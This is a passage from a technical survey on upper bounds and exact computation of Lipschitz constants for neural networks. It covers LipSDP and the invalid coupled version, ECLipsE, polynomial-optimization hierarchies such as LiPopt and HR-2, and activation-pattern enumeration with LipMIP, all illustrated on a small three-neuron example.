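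Rescaling the neurons had already brought the product down to √5, so on this network LipSDP gains nothing over a well-scaled product. It does on the network ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x − 10). The best rescaled product is 3, while LipSDP proves a bound of 2 with multipliers 1 and 2:

4u² − (a − b)² − 2a(2u − a) − 4b(u − b) = (2u − a − b)² + 2b².

Here the bound is exact, because the slope is 2 between x = 0 and x = 10.

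Ignoring the biases can also make the bound arbitrarily loose. Suppose d neurons compute ReLU(x) with output weight 1, and another d compute the same function with output weight −1. The two groups cancel, so the Lipschitz constant is 0. If we change the biases of the second group so that its neurons compute ReLU(x − 1), the output rises with slope d between 0 and 1. Both networks have the same weights, so LipSDP gives them the same bound, which must be at least d. Kuang and colleagues prove that networks of this kind exist for both ReLU and tanh, and point out that in deeper networks the excess can multiply from layer to layer.

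### More layers and more multipliers

For a deeper network, we add up the inequalities of all hidden neurons. Let Δy_k be the change in the output of hidden layer k, with Δy_0 = Δx, and let T_k hold that layer's multipliers. The condition becomes

ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖W_K Δy_(K−1)‖² − 2 Σ Δy_kᵀ T_k (W_k Δy_(k−1) − Δy_k) ≥ 0

for all values of the changes, with the sum running over the hidden layers. Because one SDP covers the whole network, the directions in which successive layers stretch their inputs enter the calculation together.

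Fazlyab and colleagues offered three versions with different numbers of multipliers. LipSDP-Layer has one per hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron has one per neuron, and LipSDP-Network has one per neuron plus one for every pair of neurons. For five hidden layers of 100 neurons, LipSDP-Layer has 5 multipliers, LipSDP-Neuron has 500, and LipSDP-Network has 125,250. The running network has a single hidden layer, so LipSDP-Layer has only one multiplier to choose, and its best bound is 2.301 instead of 2.236.

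That figure depends on how the neurons are scaled. Kuang and colleagues note that rescaling neurons can loosen the LipSDP-Layer bound but leaves the LipSDP-Neuron bound unchanged, since the multipliers adjust to compensate. Syed and Hu (2025) point out in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that the product bound is one of the SDP's feasible solutions. LipSDP-Neuron is therefore never worse than the product bound, even when the neurons are rescaled to make the product as small as possible.

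In the 2019 tests on digit classifiers with five hidden layers, LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than SeqLip and the averaging method of Combettes and Pesquet. Fazlyab and colleagues also concluded that the true constants were very close to ‖W_K … W_1‖, the norm of the network without its activations, which they call a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. The running network shows that it is not a lower bound, since its norm is √5 and its constant is √2. The norm is instead a lower bound on the result of any valid method that ignores biases, because large enough positive biases turn on every ReLU in some region. Other weights-only methods therefore could not have improved much on LipSDP-Neuron for the tested networks, although the true constants could still be much smaller.

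### The error in the coupled version

LipSDP-Network, which Fazlyab and colleagues presented as the most accurate version, is wrong. For each pair of neurons i and j, it adds the inequality

(Δy_i − Δy_j)((Δz_i − Δz_j) − (Δy_i − Δy_j)) ≥ 0.

The slope restriction holds when we compare one function at two points. The idea was that it should also hold between two neurons, because all neurons apply the same activation. But Δy_i and Δy_j are changes that start at different points on the curve, so one neuron can be on the flat part of the ReLU while the other is on the sloping part.

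Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) disproved the inequality with two ReLUs in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*. The input of one rises from −1.5 to 0 and that of the other from 0 to 1. Then Δz = (1.5, 1) and Δy = (0, 1), so the left side is (−1)(0.5 + 1) = −1.5. They also found a network with two tanh neurons that closely follows a cosine curve. Its Lipschitz constant is about 1, but the coupled version certifies every positive bound for it.

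A similar failure is easy to check by hand for ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x). Both neurons receive the same change u, so Δz_i − Δz_j = 0 and the left side of the coupled inequality is −(a − b)². With a coupled multiplier of 1/2 and no others, the S-procedure leaves

ρu² − (a − b)² + (a − b)² = ρu²,

which is nonnegative even for ρ = 0. The coupled version thus "proves" that the function is constant, but it climbs from 0 to 1 between x = −1 and x = 0.

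The proof is sound if T is diagonal, so LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer remain valid. Pauli and colleagues restated the theorem with this restriction. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) adopts it and cites the counterexamples as the reason. Anyone who runs older LipSDP code should check which version it uses, because a bound computed with coupled multipliers is not guaranteed to hold.

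### Why large networks are expensive

The matrix in the SDP has a row for every input and every hidden neuron. According to ul Abdeen and colleagues, the time to solve the SDP grows with the cube of the number of neurons. The 2019 measurements fit this fairly well. For one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 82 seconds with 1,500 neurons and 735 seconds with 3,000, about nine times as long. LipSDP-Layer, which reduces the number of multipliers from 3,000 to one but leaves the matrix the same size, took 473 seconds for the larger network, only about a third less.

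Faster computers have not removed the problem. In *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025) ran LipSDP with a commercial solver and a 60-second limit, and it could handle up to nine hidden layers of 64 neurons, or 576 neurons. On one larger digit classifier, the LipSDP bound was at least 356% above their estimate from sampled slopes. This gap overstates LipSDP's error by an unknown amount, because the sampled estimate is a slope the network actually reaches, which makes it a lower bound, and the true constant lies between the two values. Their estimate also covers a limited domain, while LipSDP's bound has to hold everywhere.

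The simplest remedy is to cut the network into blocks of a few layers, bound each block with LipSDP, and multiply the results. Fazlyab and colleagues used this method to bound a network with 500 hidden layers and 50,000 neurons in about 12 minutes with one multiplier per neuron, and in about four minutes with one per layer. Multiplying the block bounds brings back some of the looseness of the product bound, but only at the cuts, so the result can still be much tighter than multiplying the bounds of every layer. Kuang and colleagues cite a test in the 2019 paper, on a random network with 100 layers, as evidence that the product bound can be loose by a factor of more than 10^20.

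### Splitting the constraint without losing accuracy

*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) divides the problem into smaller ones without loosening the bound. Each neuron's inequality involves only its own layer and the one before it, so most of the large matrix is zero, and the nonzero blocks form a band along the diagonal. A matrix with this pattern has no negative eigenvalues exactly when it is a sum of smaller matrices that each cover two neighbouring layers and have no negative eigenvalues.

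For a network with 100 inputs and 20 hidden layers of 100 neurons, splitting replaces one constraint with 2,100 rows by 20 constraints with 200 rows each. The advantage over LipSDP therefore grows with depth. Splitting does not help with width, and the constraint for a network with a single hidden layer of 3,000 neurons cannot be split.

Xue and colleagues also offer a setting that tightens the estimates by making the matrix less sparse. In the 2019 formulation, the only multipliers beyond one per neuron are the coupled ones, which Pauli and colleagues showed to be invalid. A user who wants a certificate should therefore check that T stays diagonal before relying on the tighter values.

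### Replacing the constraint with an eigenvalue

General SDP solvers need a lot of memory. We can avoid them by moving the constraint into the objective and minimizing

ρ + c · max(0, −λ_min),

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the LipSDP matrix and c is a large enough penalty. The software that trains neural networks can reduce this quantity step by step, as it would a training loss. LipDiff, which Wang, Hu and co-authors published in 2024, and EP-LipSDP are methods of this kind.

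In exchange, the constraint may hold only approximately when the calculation stops. Suppose the smallest eigenvalue is still −δ. For a network with one hidden layer, ‖Δy‖ ≤ ‖W1‖‖Δx‖, so the violation is worth at most δ(1 + ‖W1‖²)‖Δx‖², and we can repair the bound:

L² ≤ ρ + δ(1 + ‖W1‖²).

For the running network with ρ = 5 and δ = 0.01, this gives L² ≤ 5.03 and L ≤ 2.243. The repair is valid only if δ does not underestimate the violation. Iterative eigenvalue methods usually approach λ_min from above, which makes the violation look smaller than it is. Power iteration has the same problem with spectral norms. A complete eigenvalue decomposition avoids it, but ul Abdeen and colleagues note that the computation again grows cubically with the number of neurons.

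For training, ul Abdeen and colleagues check the constraints only on random low-dimensional subspaces. A matrix can pass this check and still have a negative eigenvalue, so the finished network needs a full check. They also state that LipSDP can split into an independent SDP for each layer, but the solution for each layer is its squared spectral norm, so the split only recovers the product bound. For the running network, these solutions are 2 and 3, with product 6, while LipSDP gives ρ = 5.

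### Going through the network layer by layer

In the hand calculation, completing the squares in u and v left an expression in a, b and c alone. Xu and Sivaranjani's ECLipsE (2024) repeats this step through the network, so that it only has to handle one layer at a time. Syed and Hu write the recursion as

M_1 = I, M_(k+1) = 2Λ_k − Λ_k W_k M_k⁻¹ W_kᵀ Λ_k,

where Λ_k is a diagonal matrix containing the multipliers of layer k, divided by ρ. After the last hidden layer, the bound is

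L² ≤ ‖W_K M_K⁻¹ W_Kᵀ‖.

Any choice of Λ_k that keeps every M_k positive definite (all its eigenvalues above zero) gives a valid bound. ECLipsE finds each Λ_k by solving a small SDP. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026), which applies such bounds to controllers, reviews ECLipsE among the scalable methods. ECLipsE's memory use does not depend on the network's depth, and its running time grows in proportion to the depth.

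ECLipsE-Fast replaces the small SDPs with a formula. It gives every neuron in layer k the same entry in Λ_k,

1/‖W_k M_k⁻¹ W_kᵀ‖.

For the running network this entry is 1/2. M_2 then multiplies the direction (1, −1, 0) by 1/2 and (0, 0, 1) by 3/4, so L² ≤ 2/(1/2) + 1/(3/4) ≈ 5.333 and L ≤ 2.309. The calculation is quick because the formula for Λ_k uses only the weights up to layer k, although the best Λ_k depends on the weights of later layers.

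Syed and Hu proved that other formulas are also valid. ECLipsE-SN multiplies the ECLipsE-Fast entry by any number c between 0 and 2. For the running network, c ≈ 1.09 reduces the bound to 2.301, the smallest possible with one multiplier per layer. ECLipsE-GC gives each neuron its own entry, c divided by the sum of the absolute values in that neuron's row of W_k M_k⁻¹ W_kᵀ. The running network's row sums are 2, 2 and 1, so with c = 1 the entries are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. These are the multipliers from the hand calculation divided by 5, so ECLipsE-GC reaches √5 without solving an SDP.

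| Method | Multipliers | Bound for the running network |
|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | One per layer, from a formula | 2.449 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | One per layer, from a formula | 2.309 |
| LipSDP-Layer | One per layer, optimized | 2.301 |
| ECLipsE-GC | One per neuron, from a formula | 2.236 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | One per neuron, optimized | 2.236 |
| True Lipschitz constant | | 1.414 |

On larger networks, no single formula always gives the smallest bound. Syed and Hu tested four digit classifiers with 100 to 400 neurons per layer and got the best results with ECLipsE-Shift, which treats the diagonal of W_k M_k⁻¹ W_kᵀ separately from the rest. It reduced the ECLipsE-Fast bound by between 3% and 8%, for example from 18.79 to 17.32 on the narrowest network. ECLipsE-GC gave a larger bound than ECLipsE-Fast on three of the four classifiers. On random networks with 100 layers of 100 neurons, however,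 ECLipsE-GC gave the smallest bound, reducing it from 74.57 to 67.64. All of these bounds are valid, so a user can compute them with several values of c and keep the smallest.

The freedom to choose c also lets the method tolerate numerical error. If power iteration underestimates a norm inside the recursion by 1%, ECLipsE-Fast behaves like ECLipsE-SN with c slightly above 1, which is still valid. Only the norm in the final step has to be a true upper bound.

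Some of the improvement over the product bound can be achieved without an SDP. Kuang and colleagues tested this in 2026 on a digit classifier with three layers of 100 neurons, for which the product bound was 26.78. ECLipsE reduced the bound to 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds, and they expected LipSDP to take several times longer. Searching for the best rescaling of the neurons and then multiplying norms gave 21.94 in 31 seconds, achieving 54% of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time. They report that the gap between the two methods almost disappears for some networks, such as those trained with an adaptive optimizer. For this classifier the gap still matters, since replacing 21.94 by 17.88 enlarges every certified radius by 23%.

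### Using slope limits that depend on the region

The SDP can recover some of the information in the biases if we restrict the inputs. In a small region, a ReLU may be on throughout, which fixes its slope at 1, or off throughout, which fixes it at 0. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) extends the layer-by-layer method to allow different slope limits for each neuron, and uses the input region to calculate tighter bounds. These are still strict upper bounds, and they approach the slope given by automatic differentiation as the region shrinks.

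For the running network, two regions are enough to find the exact global constant. Where x1 ≥ 0, the second neuron is off, so b = 0, and with multipliers of 2 for the other two neurons we have

2(u² + v²) − (a + c)² − 4a(u − a) − 4c(v − c) = 2(u − a)² + 2(v − c)² + (a − c)².

This proves a bound of √2 on that half of the plane. By symmetry, the same bound holds where x1 ≤ 0. A straight segment between any two inputs crosses the line x1 = 0 at most once, or lies along it, so we can apply the bound to each piece and add the results. So L ≤ √2, which is the true value of L.

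In a large network, the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons whose state is undecided. According to Kuang and colleagues, Biertümpfel and co-authors (2026) accept this growth and combine an SDP with an exponential-time algorithm.

### Convolutions, skip connections and sorting

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed writing each convolution in a network as an ordinary weight matrix. This is correct, but the matrices become so large that the SDP is impractical for most image networks. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer developed versions that use the layers' structure instead, for one-dimensional convolutions in 2023 and for more general architectures in 2024.

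Skip connections need only a small change. In a residual block the output changes by Δx + W2Δy, so this expression replaces W2Δy in the inequality. The improvement can be large. For the block x − ReLU(x), adding the bounds of the two branches gives 1 + 1 = 2. With ρ = 1 and a multiplier of 1, the SDP's condition is

u² − (u − a)² − 2a(u − a) = a² ≥ 0,

so the bound is 1, which is exact. Twenty such blocks in a row get a bound of 1 from multiplying the SDP bounds, instead of about a million. Several kinds of layer with a built-in Lipschitz bound, including one for residual networks, come from the same matrix inequality.

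GroupSort, an activation common in networks with small Lipschitz constants, divides the neurons into groups and sorts the values in each group. An output can depend on every input in its group, so separate slope limits for each neuron do not describe GroupSort. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) addresses such activations. Sorting satisfies other quadratic constraints. It leaves the sum of a group unchanged, so the sum of the output changes equals the sum of the input changes, and it never increases the Euclidean distance between two sets of values for the same group. Each constraint can have its own multiplier in the S-procedure, like the ReLU inequalities.

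### Bounds for the maximum norm

These bounds all use the 2-norm. Fazlyab and colleagues convert them to other norms with the usual dimension factors, and for the ∞-norm this can undo the improvement. In the running example, the LipSDP bound becomes √2 · √5 ≈ 3.162, which is worse than the bound of 3 from multiplying absolute row sums.

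## Tighter bounds by polynomial optimization

Converting a 2-norm bound to the ∞-norm can loosen it by a factor of up to √n, so for the ∞-norm it is often better to bound the slope directly. We can do this with polynomial optimization, by writing the steepest slope as the maximum of a polynomial and proving an upper bound on that maximum. The bound gets tighter with more computing time and memory.

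### The steepest slope as a polynomial

As in the free-gates bound, let Λ_k be the diagonal matrix of the gates in layer k, now written u1, u2 and so on. By the definition of the dual norm, the Lipschitz constant of a network with one output is at most the maximum of

tᵀ W_1ᵀ Λ_1 W_2ᵀ … Λ_(K−1) W_Kᵀ

over all gates and all directions t with ‖t‖ ≤ 1. Multiplied out, this is a polynomial with one term for each path through the network. Each term contains one entry of t and one gate from every hidden layer, so the degree is K, the number of weight matrices.

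For the ∞-norm, each entry of t can be anything between −1 and 1. The polynomial of the running network is

p = t1(u1 + u2) + t2u3.

If the gates can take any values from 0 to 1, the maximum is 3, the same as the product of the layer norms in this norm. The true constant is 2. The bound is larger because, like LipSDP, it ignores the biases.

### Proving a bound on a polynomial

We can prove that p never exceeds a number λ by writing λ − p as a sum of terms that obviously cannot be negative. For the running network,

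3 − p = (1 − u1) + u1(1 − t1) + (1 − u2) + u2(1 − t1) + (1 − u3) + u3(1 − t2).

No factor on the right can be negative, so p ≤ 3. Given a list of permitted terms, a computer can search for such a proof by finding the coefficients that minimize λ. Allowing terms of higher degree cannot raise λ and may lower it, and the resulting sequence of problems is called a hierarchy.

One well-known hierarchy, introduced by Jean Lasserre in 2001, uses sums of squares, sometimes multiplied by the constraints. Magron and Wang (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, also explain its dual form, which uses averages. We look for the probability distribution over points that gives p the largest average. This average equals the maximum of p, because the distribution can put all its weight on the best point. The average of a polynomial is a linear function of the averages of its monomials, which are called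 moments. In the running example, the averages of t1u1, t1u2 and t2u3 become three new variables, and we maximize their sum.

These variables can't take arbitrary values, because the average of a square is never negative. To enforce this, we list all monomials up to degree d and put the average of every product of two of them into a table, the moment matrix of order d. For one direction variable t and one gate u, the first-order matrix is

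[[1, E(t), E(u)], [E(t), E(t²), E(tu)], [E(u), E(tu), E(u²)]],

where E stands for the average. The matrix has no negative eigenvalues exactly when the average of q² is nonnegative for every polynomial q of degree at most d. A constraint g ≥ 0 adds the condition that the average of g·q² is nonnegative, for every q of a limited degree.

Maximizing under these conditions is a semidefinite program. Every distribution over permitted points satisfies the conditions, so the result is never below the true maximum. The result can be too high because lists of numbers that don't come from any such distribution may also satisfy the conditions. Raising the order excludes more of these lists. If the variables are bounded and the constraints encode this in a suitable form, the results converge to the true maximum as the order increases.

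The size of the moment matrix limits the order of relaxation we can solve. With n variables, the matrix of order d has binomial(n + d, d) rows. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons, the inputs, directions and gates add up to 2,068 variables. The first-order matrix has 2,069 rows, and the second-order matrix has more than two million.

### LiPopt: free gates and linear programs

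*Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) replaces semidefinite programs with linear programs, which solvers can handle at much larger sizes. Its method, LiPopt, leaves the gates free and rescales all variables to lie between 0 and 1. It then writes λ − p as a sum of products of the factors x_j and 1 − x_j with nonnegative coefficients. Comparing coefficients on both sides gives linear equations, so finding the smallest λ is a linear program. The products must be allowed a degree of at least K, because p has degree K.

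The proof of p ≤ 3 above has this form, up to the rescaling, and uses the lowest possible degree. Higher degrees cannot improve the bound, because LiPopt converges to the maximum of the free-gate problem, which is 3. LiPopt can give a tighter bound if we restrict the inputs. Where x1 ≥ 0, the second gate is fixed at 0 and the maximum drops to 2. By symmetry, the maximum is also 2 where x1 ≤ 0, and joining the two halves as we did for LipSDP proves a global bound of 2.

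The linear programs are also too large without further measures. For a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, there are about 1.5 million products of degree 2 and 930 million of degree 3. LiPopt uses the network's missing connections to reduce this number. It groups each neuron of the last hidden layer with all the inputs and neurons that lead to it, and allows only products within a group. In a convolutional network, group size grows with the cube of the depth. If each neuron has at most r incoming connections in no particular pattern, group size can grow like r to the power K. In a fully connected network, each group contains nearly everything, so the number of products falls much less.

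Leaving out products never makes a bound invalid, but it can stop the bounds from converging. The usual condition for convergence is the running intersection property, which requires an ordering of the groups in which each group's overlap with all the earlier ones lies inside a single earlier group. LiPopt's groups have this property in fully connected networks but may lack it in sparse ones. A sparse hierarchy that converges may still do so more slowly than the full one. *A Characterization for Tightness of the Sparse Moment-SOS Hierarchy* (Nie, Qu and colleagues, 2024) points to problems where the full hierarchy reaches the exact value at a finite order and the sparse one does not.

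Latorre and colleagues tested LiPopt on a digit classifier with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, after removing 95% of its weights without loss of accuracy. For the score of the digit 8, multiplying the layer norms gave a bound of 691.5. A first-order semidefinite relaxation of the free-gate problem gave 98.8, and LiPopt gave 94.6 with degree 3 and 88.3 with degree 4. The steepest slope found at 50,000 random inputs was 84.2, so the best bound is at most 5% too high. Free gates therefore add little to the bound on this network, although they add 50% on the running network.

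### Encoding when each ReLU is on

Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, kept the information that LiPopt discards. If z is the input of a neuron, including its bias, they require its gate u to satisfy

u(u − 1) = 0 and (u − ½)z ≥ 0.

The equation forces u to be 0 or 1. The inequality then requires u = 1 when z is positive and u = 0 when z is negative. Similar conditions describe the ReLU's output, which the gates of later layers depend on.

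At z = 0 the gate can take either value, so the maximum covers the slopes on both sides of a kink. Chen and colleagues warn that other layers need more care. For example, max(x, x) equals x, so its slope is 1. But a program that assigns max a slope of 0 whenever its two inputs are equal will calculate a slope of 0 everywhere, and any bound based on that calculation would be false.

With these conditions, the maximum of p for the running network is 2, because the first two gates can never both be 1. A relaxation of low order can still miss this. At first order, the gate conditions

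g1 = (u1 − ½)(x1 − 0.1) ≥ 0 and g2 = (u2 − ½)(−x1 − 0.1) ≥ 0

only have to hold on average. Suppose the inputs lie between −10 and 10, and consider the following distribution. With probability 0.99, x1 is 0 and both gates are on, which is impossible in the real network. With probability 0.01, x1 is 10 and only the first gate is on. The large positive values in the second case make up for the violations in the first, so that g1 averages 0 and g2 averages 0.001. If t1, t2 and u3 are always 1, the average of p is 0.99 · 3 + 0.01 · 2 = 2.99. The first-order bound therefore cannot be below 2.99.

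The second order gives exactly 2. It allows us to multiply g1 and g2 by the square of 1 − u1 − u2, and then

1 − u1 − u2 = 10(1 − u1 − u2)²(g1 + g2).

This holds for every x1 and all four combinations of the two gates, as substituting them confirms. The right side cannot be negative, so u1 + u2 ≤ 1. The rest of the proof is the same as for free gates:

2 − p = (1 − u1 − u2) + u1(1 − t1) + u2(1 − t1) + (1 − u3) + u3(1 − t2).

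The remaining terms also have sum-of-squares forms allowed at second order. The proof covers the whole plane without limiting the inputs. With seven variables, the moment matrix grows from 8 rows at first order to 36 at second order.

### A cheaper relaxation and its weakness

A second-order matrix with two million rows is too large to handle, and dividing the variables into groups does not reduce the size enough. Every gate condition in a fully connected layer involves all the inputs, so for 784 inputs the matrix for each group would still have more than 309,000 rows.

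Chen and colleagues therefore gave each neuron's input its own variable z, so that a gate condition involves only u and z. Their heuristic relaxation, HR-2, applies second-order conditions to each pair (u, z) and to each input paired with its direction variable, using matrices with only six rows each. A single first-order matrix connects all the variables, and the equations defining z from the network's inputs enter only through averages of degree at most two. For the digit classifier with 500 hidden neurons, this first-order matrix has 2,569 rows.

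HR-2 always gives a valid upper bound, but on the running network, with inputs again limited to between −10 and 10, the bound cannot be below 2.98. HR-2 lets each neuron have its own distribution of x1:

- For the first neuron, x1 is 0.1 with probability 0.99, and the gate is on. Otherwise x1 is −9.9 and the gate is off.
- For the second neuron, x1 is −0.1 with probability 0.99, and the gate is on. Otherwise x1 is 9.9 and the gate is off.

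Each distribution satisfies its own gate condition exactly. The two distributions of x1 differ, but they have the same mean, 0, and the same variance, 0.99, and HR-2 compares only these two moments. Each gate is on with probability 0.99, so the average of p can reach 2 · 0.99 + 1 = 2.98.

Raising the order within the pairs does not help, because real distributions satisfy the conditions of every order. The running network is a counterexample to an argument, sketched by Chen and colleagues, that the low-order link between the pairs is enough once the order within them is high. Their argument assumes that the averages in the large matrix come from the same joint distribution as the pairs, but the relaxation does not guarantee this.

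### Bounds and running times

The table shows bounds that Chen and colleagues computed in the ∞-norm on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The first five networks have random weights, and the last is a trained digit classifier. HR-1 is a first-order version of their heuristic, and the number after LiPopt is the permitted degree. The last column gives the steepest slope found at 50,000 random inputs, so the Lipschitz constant is at least that large.

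| Inputs and hidden layers | LiPopt-3 | LiPopt-4 | HR-1 or HR-2 | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 80, sparse | 1.55 in 2 s | 1.43 in 128 s | HR-2: 1.45 in 3 s | 1.05 |
| 80, 80, nearly dense | 4.68 in 71 s | Out of memory | HR-2: 2.68 in 10 s | 1.86 |
| 40, 40, 10, sparse | 0.56 in 4 s | 0.29 in 322 s | HR-1: 0.50 in 271 s | 0.20 |
| 40, 40, 10, less sparse | 1.68 in 5 s | 0.85 in 7.8 hours | HR-1: 1.16 in 166 s | 0.48 |
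| 40, 40, 10, dense | 3.57 in 6 s | Out of memory | HR-1: 2.05 in 174 s | 0.62 |
| 784, 500, trained | Out of memory | Not reported | HR-2: 14.56 in 3.4 hours | 9.69 |

LiPopt-4 gave the tightest bound whenever it finished, even though it treats the gates as free variables. On these networks, a higher degree tightened the bound more than information about the gates did. HR-2 and HR-1 do better on dense networks, where LiPopt-4 runs out of memory and LiPopt-3 is loose.

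Chen and colleagues also tried a plain first-order relaxation with the gate conditions. On the random networks with one hidden layer, it gave nearly the same global bounds as HR-2, which they attribute to the small size of the networks. The size of the domain is probably another reason, because they call a bound global if it covers inputs between −10 and 10. The distributions that made the relaxations loose on the running network relied on rare inputs far from the origin. When inputs could vary by only 0.1, HR-2 was clearly tighter on the denser networks. On the trained classifier, HR-2 lowered the global bound from 17.85 to 14.56 but took about four times as long.

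The limit of 10 also means that the bounds are not proved for the whole input space, since some activation patterns may occur only at larger inputs. This makes no difference for images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

To certify the digit classifier, Chen and colleagues bounded the difference between every pair of scores, which takes 45 bounds for ten classes. At 3.4 hours each, the bounds would take more than six days to compute, but they then apply to every image with pixel values from −2 to 2. Their values ranged from 7.36 to 10.23. With these bounds, the predicted class was provably stable for 90.2% of the 10,000 test images when each pixel could change by 0.05, and for 67.6% when it could change by 0.1.

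Chen and colleagues compare the second figure with the 65% that Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang certified for the same network in 2018. The comparison is slightly unfair because the 65% counts only correctly classified images, while the new test checks only that the predicted class stays the same.

Their other certification test is harder to interpret. They trained a network with 80 inputs to separate points near a sphere of radius 1 from points near a sphere of radius 2, and then tried to certify a million random points with coordinates between −2.9 and 2.9. For changes of up to 0.05, HR-2 certified 37% of these points and LiPopt-3 certified none. A typical test point is about 15 away from the origin, far outside both spheres, so we can infer little from these percentages about data like the training data.

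### Depth and later work

Each additional hidden layer raises the degree of the polynomial by one, so LiPopt has to start at a higher degree and its groups grow. HR-2 and HR-1 become harder to apply from the second hidden layer on, because p then contains products of three variables and a first-order moment matrix contains only products of two.

We could replace each product of two gates with a new variable, but two layers of 100 neurons would need 10,000 new variables, which Chen and colleagues considered too many for any SDP solver. They instead propose adding a three-row matrix for each combination of an input, a gate in the first layer and a gate in the second. A network with 40 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 10 neurons has 16,000 such combinations, and a fully connected digit classifier with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons has 23.5 million.

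Later work has advanced the theory and other applications more than it has increased the size of the networks that can be handled. *A Sublevel Moment-SOS Hierarchy for Polynomial Optimization* (2021) adds intermediate steps between the first and second orders of the hierarchy. On a random network with 10 hidden neurons, these steps reduced the global bound from 0.72 to the exact value of 0.69 but increased the computation time from 0.1 to 26 seconds. *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2024) uses sparse hierarchies to prove properties of binary networks.

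In April 2026, *Composition and tensor train structure in polynomial optimization* (2026) returned to neural networks as a test case, with a cubic polynomial as the activation. The network passes a state of three numbers through up to 20 stages, and the method bounds the values the state can take. The paper mentions Lipschitz constants only as an earlier application. Methods related to LipSDP have handled depth more easily because they can split the calculation by layer, as *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024) does.

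## Computing the constant exactly and why this is hard

A ReLU network has finitely many activation patterns, and its gradient is constant within each one. We can compute the Lipschitz constant exactly by finding every pattern that occurs and taking the largest gradient norm among them. This search can take exponential time, and results from complexity theory suggest that no exact method can avoid this on every network. Polynomial relaxations replace the search with inequalities, which may also allow patterns that never occur.

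### Enumerating activation patterns

Each of the eight on/off patterns of the three neurons in our running example corresponds to three linear inequalities on the input, and a linear program can check whether any input satisfies all three. This check rules out the two patterns in which the first two neurons are both on, leaving the six we found by hand. Among these six, the gradient with the largest norm is (1, 1), so L = √2 ≈ 1.414.

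Testing every conceivable pattern is hopeless for larger networks, because 100 neurons already have about 10^30 of them. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, describe an algorithm that skips most of them by working through the layers in order:

1. Start with the whole input space as a single region.
2. Within a region, the input of each neuron in the next layer is a linear function plus a constant, so the neuron switches on or off along a flat boundary. Cut the region along these boundaries.
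3. Use a linear program to discard every piece that has no interior.
4. Record the network's linear function on each remaining piece and go on to the next layer.

The number of pieces depends strongly on the number of inputs. In a plane, n lines create at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces. Three lines can create seven, but the network in the running example has six because two of its lines are parallel. With one hidden layer of 100 neurons, there are at most 5,051 pieces to check for two inputs, but there can be about 19 trillion for ten. For d inputs, K weight matrices and layers of at most n neurons, checking them all takes n^((K−1)d) times a polynomial in the size of the network's description.

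### A slope that does not exist

Discarding pieces without an interior also avoids the false slopes that software can return at kinks. If we set the first two biases of the running network to zero, its first two terms become ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1), which equals x1 and so has slope 1. Backpropagation, which computes slopes with the chain rule, can return 2 at x1 = 0 if it uses 1 as the slope of both ReLUs there.

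A search over patterns makes the same mistake if it accepts boundary points. At x1 = 0, the conditions x1 ≥ 0 and −x1 ≥ 0 both hold, so the search counts the pattern with both neurons on as possible. For the whole network with zero biases, it then returns 3 in the ∞-norm instead of the exact value, 2. The result is still a valid upper bound, because adding false slopes to a maximum cannot lower it.

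Jordan and Dimakis exclude this error with a condition they call general position. For every set of k neurons in a network with d inputs, the points where all k neurons have input exactly zero must either form a finite union of flat pieces of dimension d − k or not exist. In the plane, this means each neuron switches along lines, the lines of two neurons meet only at isolated points, and the lines of three neurons never meet at one point. The running example network satisfies the condition, but the version with zero biases does not.

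In general position, a point where k neurons switch touches 2^k regions, one for each on/off combination of those neurons. If the chain rule uses a slope of either 0 or 1 for each of these neurons, the result is the true gradient in one of the regions. Slopes between 0 and 1 give weighted averages of the true gradients, which cannot be steeper than the steepest of them.

Networks with generic weights are in general position, but some common design choices break this condition. If a network has no biases, all neurons in its first hidden layer switch at the origin, so the condition fails when that layer has more neurons than the network has inputs. If this is the only hidden layer, a search that accepts the origin can turn on any combination of neurons there, so it only recovers the free-gates bound. Rounding weights to a few bits can also make neurons' boundaries coincide.

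### Backpropagation as a mixed-integer program

Jordan and Dimakis's program LipMIP encodes one run of a network and the backpropagation that follows it as a mixed-integer program, so that a standard solver can search directly for the input with the steepest gradient. VHAGaR, which bounds the smallest safe margin, also uses such a solver but encodes two runs of a network.

LipMIP first computes a range l ≤ z ≤ u for the input z of every neuron. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron's state is undecided and it gets a binary variable a. Two inequalities link this variable to z:

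l(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ u·a.

They force z ≥ 0 when a = 1 and z ≤ 0 when a = 0. During backpropagation, a value y arrives from the later layers, and the neuron passes on v = a·y. This product is not linear, but if y lies between p and q, four linear inequalities describe it exactly:

p·a ≤ v ≤ q·a and y − q(1 − a) ≤ v ≤ y − p(1 − a).

When a = 0 the first pair forces v = 0, and when a = 1 the second pair forces v = y.

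An implementation should use the inequalities above for z rather than those printed in the appendix of Jordan and Dimakis. The printed ones exclude inputs between −1 and 0 to an undecided neuron. Such inputs can occur, so excluding them can make the result smaller than the true constant.

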